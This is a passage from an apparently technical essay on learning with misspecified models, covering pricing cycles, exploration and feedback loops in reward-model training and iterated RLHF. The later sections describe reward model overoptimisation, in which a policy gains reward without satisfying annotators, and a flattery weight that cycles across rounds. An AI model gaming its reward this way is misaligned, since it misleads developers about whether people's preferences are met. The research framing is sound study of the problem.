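Esponda and Pouzo proved that if behaviour converges, it converges to a Berk–Nash equilibrium. Their proof adds small random shocks to payoffs and assumes that people maximise their immediate payoff. It does not guarantee that behaviour converges, or that a learner can reach every equilibrium.

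### Estimates that undermine themselves

In one of Esponda and Pouzo's examples, a seller chooses between two prices. On average, she sells 34 units when the price is 2, and 2 units when it is 10. She assumes that sales are a − b × price, with a between 33 and 40 and b between 3 and 3.5. The line through both points is 42 − 4 × price, which is outside these limits.

If the seller always charges 10, she earns 20, but every line that fits her data predicts revenue of at least 53 at a price of 2, so she switches. If she always charges 2, the best-fitting demand line is 40 − 3 × price, which predicts revenue of 100 at a price of 10, so she switches back. In the only equilibrium, she charges 2 on 35 occasions out of 36 and 10 on the other. The belief that supports this predicts revenue of about 67 at either price, although the true figures are 68 at 2 and 20 at 10, so she keeps charging 10 occasionally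 and never learns how much less it earns.

Nyarko (1991), in *Learning in mis-specified models and the possibility of cycles*, studied a seller who assumes that demand responds to price in the same way at every price. Fudenberg, Romanyuk and Strack (2017), in *Active learning with a misspecified prior*, explain why her prices cycle. Demand actually responds weakly when prices are low and strongly when they are high. After charging a low price, she therefore infers that demand responds weakly everywhere and raises her price, and after charging a high price, she infers that it responds strongly everywhere and lowers it.

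They then add a third, middle price about which her two candidate models make the same prediction, so she learns nothing by charging it. An impatient seller eventually charges it for ever, and her belief stops changing. A sufficiently patient seller never stops experimenting with the outer prices, because whenever she is unsure which model is right, she expects a large gain from finding out. On their normalised scale, the middle price earns −0.3 and the outer prices −1.3. Her patience would be an advantage if one of the models were right, but neither is, so she keeps giving up earnings for information that never settles the question.

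*Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification* (Dai, Chen and Qian, 2026) classifies what can happen to a learner with two candidate models and two actions. The learner uses Thompson sampling, drawing a model at random from the posterior and acting as if it were right.

| Data from each model's recommended action | What happens to the belief |
|---|---|
| favour that model | settles on one model; chance and the starting belief determine which |
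| favour the same model whichever action is taken | settles on that model from any start |
| favour the other model | never settles, but its long-run distribution is the same from any start |

The last row describes a kind of single target, since the prior has no lasting influence on how often the learner holds each belief. But there is no value of θ to report, and the learner keeps choosing the worse action some of the time.

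In their pricing example, the seller is unsure about the level of demand and wrong about how strongly it responds to price. If she underestimates the response, a high price sells less than either of her models predicts. The low sales favour the low-demand model, which recommends a low price, so she may switch between high and low prices for ever. If she overestimates the response, her belief settles, though possibly on the wrong model.

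### Which limits can last

Fudenberg, Lanzani and Strack (2021), in *Limit Points of Endogenous Misspecified Learning*, give a stricter test for a resting point. Several models may fit the data from an action equally well, and the belief then keeps shifting among them, as it did between the two tied normal distributions earlier. The tied models can be grouped by the results they predict from the action, and behaviour can settle on that action only if it is optimal for every group.

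For example, suppose customers' valuations are spread evenly from 3 to 7, and a seller believes they are spread evenly either from 0 to 8 or from 2 to 10. At a price of 5, half of the customers buy, while her two models predict 3/8 and 5/8, so they are equally wrong. A price of 5 is best under the second model, and charging it while believing that model is the only Berk–Nash equilibrium. But her prices never converge to 5, because sooner or later a run of poor sales convinces her of the first model and she cuts the price.

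An action is stable if it is the single best choice under every belief over the best-fitting models. If the learner's starting beliefs are close enough to those models, it settles on that action with probability as close to one as we like. Two actions can both meet this condition, as in the effort example.

Sometimes either outcome is possible from every starting point. In another of their examples, a firm chooses low or high output, and its rival sees the choice before responding. The rival produces a high quantity two-thirds of the time after a low choice and one-third of the time after a high one. The firm wrongly believes that the rival doesn't see its choice. As a result, whichever output the firm has been producing seems best to it, although average profit is 1.83 with low output and 2.33 with high output. Fudenberg and colleagues proved that both outcomes have positive probability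 under every prior that rules out none of the firm's models.

Heidhues, Kőszegi and Strack (2021) proved that beliefs and actions converge in a class of models where the unknown quantity and the actions vary continuously and one number summarises the learner's beliefs. *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models* (Esponda, Pouzo and Yamamoto, 2019) studies when the frequency of each action converges, which can happen even if the learner never stops switching between actions.

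### How much exploration is enough

If the learner fixes the design in advance, Berk's theorem applies again. In the effort example, measuring at x = 1 and x = 2 equally often gives 1.8 from any starting point. A partial remedy is to choose some inputs at random, half of them at each value, and use the current estimate to choose the rest.

| Share of inputs chosen at random | Limit from a low estimate | Limit from a high estimate |
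|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 10% | 1.17 | 1.99 |
| 30% | 1.41 | 1.96 |
| 50% | 1.92 | 1.92 |
| 100% | 1.80 | 1.80 |

Two limits remain possible until random choices exceed 40% of the total. With 10% exploration, both learners collect unlimited data at both inputs but still disagree, because the data from their non-random choices outweigh the random data. Thompson sampling also explores, but less and less as the posterior concentrates, so it can't prevent a learner from getting stuck at one limit.

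Reweighting needs far less exploration. Suppose the learner weights each measurement by how often she wants that input to count, divided by how often she chose it. With 10% random choices, a measurement at the neglected input gets 19 times the weight of one at the favoured input, and the estimate goes to 1.8 from either starting point. The estimate is noisier, though, because the few measurements at the neglected input carry half the total weight. If she never measures at one input, reweighting cannot correct for the missing data.

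Tang, Sloman and Kaski (2025), in *Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying*, point out that active learning relies on a wrong model both to fit the data and to choose them. They split prediction error into the error of the best-fitting model, the distance from that model to the learner's own, and a term for whether the two reinforce each other. The third term is zero in the effort example. If both inputs matter equally, the average squared error is 0.4 at θ = 1.8, 0.5 at θ = 2 and 2 at θ = 1, so a learner stuck at θ = 1 has five times the best-fitting model's error. They propose choosing data that are informative, that represent later use, and whose errors tend to offset the model's. In their experiments, this did better than seeking informative data alone.

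### Choosing which preferences to ask about

The same loop can arise with preferences. Suppose a single joke in an answer falls flat and lowers the answer's reward by 0.5, while three jokes set a tone and raise it by 1.5 in total. The reward model gives every joke the same weight, b. If b starts out positive, the language model writes answers with three jokes, annotators compare these with plain answers, and b stays positive, with a fitted value of 0.5. If b starts out negative, the samples contain no jokes except occasional single ones, and comparing those with plain answers keeps b negative, with a fitted value of −0.5.

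A fixed, equal mix of the two comparisons would lead to one value of b from any start, as it did for flattery. A fixed share of at least one comparison in eight between three jokes and none is enough to ensure that b can't stay below zero.

*Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* recommends active learning because additional feedback can shrink the set of compatible rewards. In the joke example, the two kinds of comparison together would leave that set empty, since no b fits both. That would be a useful warning, but a developer in either loop would miss it because they see only one kind of comparison.

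*Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) tests targeted queries about features that an initial reward function left out. An informed prior recovered the true reward faster than the baselines, mostly within the first ten queries. The targeted queries quickly revealed information about the missing features, but none about how to balance them against the features already in the reward. These results show that the prior affects how fast the learner learns and that the choice of query affects what it can find out. They don't show that learners with different priors end with different rewards. The joke example predicts that they do, but only under its invented preferences.

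### Training on the policy's own outputs

In iterated reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers collect comparisons of the current policy's responses, retrain the reward model, optimise the policy again and repeat. (The policy here is the language model in training.)

The earlier flattery example, in which annotators like one flattering remark and dislike three, would produce a cycle. A positive weight on flattery leads to responses with three remarks, and the next comparisons give a weight of −0.5. The policy then stops flattering, apart from an occasional single remark, and the next comparisons give +0.5. A developer who trains each reward model on only the latest round would keep alternating between these two values. If she pools all rounds, the weight approaches zero, with about eight one-remark comparisons for every three-remark one. The reward model then neither rewards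 nor penalises flattery, even though annotators still like one remark and dislike three.

In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of this process with small language models, using a much larger reward model in place of human annotators. They measured overoptimisation, where the policy gains reward from its own reward model without satisfying the simulated annotators. It tended to fall from round to round, but some remained after the fourth. Pooling the comparisons from all rounds worked much better than the alternatives.

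When each round started from an earlier round's policy, the policy often failed to recover from early overoptimisation. Restarting every round from the original policy was more reliable but limited how far the policy could improve.

This is evidence that early rounds can have lasting effects, but four rounds are too few to show that the effects are permanent. The cause may also differ from the loop in the joke example. A policy whose weights carry over bad behavior may be hard to retrain even if the new reward model is accurate, and Wolf and colleagues warn that continued training can leave a policy with too little variety to improve. An experimenter could isolate the loop by starting several runs with different reward models, restarting the policy each round, and checking whether the reward models converge.

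Restarting the policy does not keep the query distribution constant, because annotators still compare responses from a policy trained on the previous reward model. Pooling keeps the first round's comparisons, but if rounds are equal in size, their share of the data falls to a quarter after four rounds and a hundredth after a hundred. To keep part of the query distribution constant, a developer would have to reserve a constant share of each round for responses from a fixed source. Using only that source would require the reward model to extrapolate to the optimised policy's responses, which is the problem that repeated rounds are meant to solve.
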